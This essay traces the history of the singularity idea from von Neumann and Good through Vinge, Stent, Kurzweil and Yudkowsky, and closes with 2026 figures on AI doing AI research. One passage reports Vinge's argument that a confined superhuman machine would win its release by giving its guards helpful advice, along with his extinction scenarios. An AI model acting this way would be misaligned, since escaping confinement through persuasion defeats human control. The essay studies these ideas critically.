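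Von Neumann also worked on machines that could build copies of themselves. According to Literary Hub, he proved in a 1948 lecture that such machines could reproduce, grow and evolve. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, explains that he saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to produce complex automata that could solve real problems. This is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than anything in Adams, although the machines would improve through inherited mutations rather than by designing better machines. In "Defense in Atomic War", an article reprinted in his collected works, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945, or grown about a thousandfold in a decade. He cited this growth, which is exponential and so doesn't reach a singularity in finite time, to show how complicated weapons work had become.

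None of this connects the conversation to machine intelligence. Ulam discusses computing and automata later in the obituary without returning to the singularity. In the Fortune essay, computers carry out "preplanned actions" and help people run industry, and von Neumann gives them less space than the climate. His argument there depends on people setting the pace, since it uses human reaction times to explain why faster technology led to larger states and armies. He did not consider machines that could think and act without waiting for people, which would undermine that explanation. Vernor Vinge, who quoted Ulam's sentence in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, also thought von Neumann had normal technological progress in mind.

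## How Vernor Vinge made the singularity a claim about AI

In von Neumann's account of accelerating technology, people determined the pace. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered what would happen once machines did. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one. He predicted that an "explosion" would follow and that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

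His better-known version came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He began by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century.

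The first step follows from the definition, because a machine that is better than everyone at everything must also be better at designing machines. But that doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose each machine designs a successor twice as capable. If the first design takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series is finished in four years, which is hyperbolic growth with a finite-time singularity. If every design takes two years, capability grows exponentially and is 32 times higher after a decade. But the improvements might also shrink. If the first successor is 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. People would still be far behind, because the first machine already surpasses them, but there would be no explosion.

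### The Omni piece

Good remarked that writers seldom made his point outside science fiction, according to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Vernor Vinge was a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He followed this with a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine.

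Vinge wrote there that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point nobody could see past. He compared this point to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. The image comes from physics, whereas Ulam's came from complex analysis, and it describes what an observer can't see rather than how fast anything grows. As evidence, Vinge wrote that novelists who set a realistic story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

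### The argument of 1993

Ten years later, Vinge developed this into a longer argument for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that computer hardware would keep improving on trend and that someone would build a machine with human-level intelligence. Greater intelligence would follow soon after and speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence, and people's models of the future would then stop working.

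Only the hardware step has a measured trend behind it. Vinge wrote that hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, and he based his dates largely on this trend. At a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the power of a human brain in ten to forty years. That gives 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's own range of 2005 to 2030 falls just inside it. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, which could leave hardware short by a factor of ten billion.

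Steady exponential growth in hardware would close even that gap sooner than one might expect. Vinge gave no doubling time, but at eighteen months, a common figure for the period, hardware would close a thousandfold gap in 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap in 50. The larger gap would delay parity until about 2042. Vinge was more pessimistic. He accepted that if brains are so powerful, the Singularity might never happen, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complex chips and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. Clock speeds did stall around 2005, but manufacturers kept raising total performance by running more processors in parallel.

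The writer Charles Platt had a simpler complaint about the timing, which was that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. Vinge replied that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Giving fixed dates prevents the forecast from being repeatedly postponed, but it doesn't address the suspicion that such forecasters usually predict events too early. Good's forecast for the twentieth century, which had seven years left, was about to become another example. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought complaints like Platt's were improper. At Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he recalled that futurists in the 1960s considered it unprofessional to dismiss a prediction because earlier ones had failed. That seems too strict, since a poor record is a reason to trust the method less, even if it can't show that a forecast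 is false.

Vinge named two critics of the idea that a machine could have a mind. The philosopher John Searle had imagined a person who knows no Chinese answering questions in Chinese by following written rules, and argued that running a program is likewise not enough for understanding. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Vinge conceded that either might be right, in which case there might be no Singularity. His only counterargument was that participants at the 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than biological tissue. He admitted that the workshop's title, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", had a lot to do with who came.

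He could have answered Searle better by saying that an intelligence explosion needs only machines that produce the right designs, whether or not they understand them, just as the person in Searle's room produces the right replies without understanding them. Penrose's objection concerns ability, so machines that do original mathematics count against it. Stent's own doubt, in 2000, was about copying the brain. He thought it too complex for anyone to be sure of having all the necessary data, and pointed out that meteorologists still could not make reliable long-term forecasts of the weather, which seems a much simpler system. But a machine might reach human-level intelligence without copying a brain.

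Vinge gave very little support for the step from human-level to greater intelligence, writing that if the first is possible there is "little doubt" about the second. Later in the essay he distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. By "weak superhumanity" he meant a human-like mind running very fast. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of thinking in under nine hours. Faster hardware might well produce such a mind once a human-level program exists. "Strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind, and speed may not be enough to produce it. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Yet his picture of the future after the Singularity depends mostly on the strong kind, for which he had no trend to extrapolate.

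Vinge used an analogy with evolution to support the claim that greater intelligence speeds up progress. Natural selection tests a change by whether animals live or die. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would produce a break as large as the one between animals and people. The analogy works best for problems that a mind can solve by thinking. Running a drug trial or building a chip factory takes time however fast the designers think, and Vinge did not estimate how much of progress depends on such work. He described the progress these machines would bring as an "exponential runaway", but he also expected each new intelligence to come on a "still-shorter time scale", which would make the growth faster than exponential.

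The last step, that models of the future fail, also rests on an analogy. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, compared people trying to imagine events after the Singularity to a flatworm trying to imagine opera. He didn't hold to this completely, since in 1993 he predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. People can probably predict some things about minds greater than their own, for instance that such minds will still need energy. Vinge's argument makes detailed forecasts unreliable, but it doesn't make everything unknowable.

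### Four routes, and no way to stop

Only one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence is AI in the usual sense, a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks might also wake up, together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. But the routes are not fully independent, because by his own account the first three depend largely on better hardware.

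Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and suspected that the internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, but in the end he was sure only that it gave people more options. He also repeated a reviewer's warning that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

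Vinge thought none of the four could be avoided if the Singularity was possible at all. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a military, economic and even artistic advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Von Neumann had made a similar case against bans in 1955. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by confining the machines or building rules into them. Vinge replied that a confined machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would find a way to get released by giving them helpful advice. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would then build machines without such strict rules. This argument relies on competitive incentives, so it is weaker where a few companies or governments control the necessary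 hardware and can check on one another.

Vinge thought the outcome could be human extinction, or a world where human-level minds are kept for narrow jobs, much as people keep animals. At best, people would become their own successors and live indefinitely. Even then, he wrote, a mind that kept growing for thousands of years might feel little kinship with the person it once was.

### What past acceleration still does

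Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he took to be about normal progress. "For me," he wrote, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." This was the decisive change in the history of the idea because it changed what caused the break. For Adams, and in von Foerster's population equation, the break came at the end of a growth curve. Vinge put it at a threshold, the level of human intelligence. An exponential curve has no special date of its own, but it crosses any given level on a particular date.

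Vinge's argument therefore did not require doubling times to shrink before the threshold. If recency bias accounted for all the acceleration that Adams saw before 1800, the 1993 argument would be no weaker. It would also hold if energy use or population grew slowly for a century. It requires hardware growth to continue only "long enough to create our post-human successors", as Vinge (2005) put it in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*. Because the past trend supports only the predicted date of the break, a separate argument about intelligence is needed to show that the break would happen.

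Vinge kept some of the older language about acceleration. His essay opens by calling accelerating technology "the central feature of this century", and he listed signs that might show the singularity was approaching. One was that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs. Another was that radical ideas would spread faster. They had once taken decades to spread and now seemed to him to take about eighteen months, although he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

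### Vinge's sources and Stent's golden age

Vinge's 1993 essay lists thirty sources, nine of them fiction. The list includes Ulam, Good, Moravec and Stent, but not Adams or von Foerster. Ulam was probably not the source of Vinge's idea, since Vinge said in 2001 that he had looked for precursors while writing the essay, a decade after the panel. Good's influence is clearer, because Vinge quoted his intelligence-explosion passage at length and credited him with capturing "the essence of the runaway", though not its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

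If any of Adams's ideas reached Vinge, they probably came through Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). Two Caltech scientists, Dickerson and Delbruck (1970), reviewed the book side by side in a piece of the same title. By Delbruck's account, Stent held that progress had been accelerating for many millennia, at first too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime, and that it would soon reach an upper limit. The idea is close to Adams's, but neither reviewer mentions him. Stent knew Adams's law by 2000, when he told the Partisan Review symposium that Adams was the one who noticed that progress speeds up exponentially. He also gave what he took to be Adams's explanation, that the more people know, the easier the next step becomes. This remark makes it plausible that the 1969 book drew on Adams, but it came thirty years later and doesn't establish that the book did.

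Stent drew the opposite conclusion from the same acceleration. He thought that insecurity creates the will to master nature, and that success removes the insecurity. Progress would therefore weaken the motivation behind it and stop, leaving a comfortable, idle society that he compared to Polynesia. He also thought that chemistry and biology were running out of deep problems. Dickerson objected that farming had also freed people from want, and that they had used the surplus to build cities and a literate civilization. Acceleration is at least compatible with an approaching end. Discover's *The Final Frontier* infers from Adams's principle that if science has limits, it might be moving fastest just before it reaches them.

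Vinge used Stent's forecast as the alternative to his own: without superhuman intelligence, he expected a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed, and "an end of progress". He also noted that Stent had named the development of transhuman intelligence as something that would break the projection, so the two men disagreed mainly about whether anyone would build such an intelligence. In the 2007 talk, Vinge still considered the Singularity the most likely future short of catastrophe, and thought that if it failed to happen, software would be the cause. He also presented a long historical curve, which the Long Now Foundation (2007) describes as running from a human's 0.3 kilowatts to power plants of 13 gigawatts. Adams had used a similar measure, but Vinge plotted power against population rather than time, so his curve can't be extended to predict a date.

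### Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tied AI back to the long-run acceleration of history. His "law of accelerating returns" is the claim that evolution and technology speed up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he contrasts this "historical exponential" view with the "intuitive linear" view, which he blames for timid forecasts. His best example at the 2000 symposium was the human genome project. According to *Partisan Review*, critics had said the project would take ten thousand years at the existing rate of sequencing, and the rate then rose as planners had expected.

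In a 2001 essay on the law, Kurzweil claimed that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. Growth of this kind has the same form as Adams's formula of squares and also stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, is therefore another threshold, the year in which he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. The genome and computer figures are measurements, but his charts of milestones going back to the origin of life are much more prone to recency bias. Vinge's argument did not depend on those charts.

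In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished three ideas: accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil; Vinge's "event horizon," beyond which prediction fails; and Good's intelligence explosion. He argued that the basic claims can support one another but none implies the others, and that the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who projects a smooth curve to the end of the century, past the arrival of superhuman AI, can't also hold that everything after superhuman AI is unpredictable. Vinge's essay contains all three ideas and connects them through superhuman intelligence, from which he derived both runaway progress and the failure of prediction.

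### The dates in December 2026

Vinge wrote in the abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in March 2023. Nobody had created it by then, although it is less clear whether people had the means. His other forecast, a range of 2005 to 2030, remains open for another four years. In a 2003 comment added to a reprint of *Technological Singularity*, Vinge said he still found the range reasonable. He died in March 2024, before it ended. In a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the novelist Bruce Sterling complained that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible, which was a fair observation, but Vinge's range had not yet begun.

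AI has begun to do some of the work of improving AI. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings by its own models.

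These figures are shares of work, and AI can do a large share of a project while speeding it up only modestly. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. The figures do show the start of the loop that Good described, but the agent still fails more than half of its research tasks, so it is not yet his ultraintelligent machine.

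The wider economy shows much less acceleration. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. At that rate, output per hour doubles in about 33 years. This gives no sign so far of a general runaway, though it doesn't refute Vinge, whose premise was about greater-than-human intelligence. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, ten years after Vinge's range ends.
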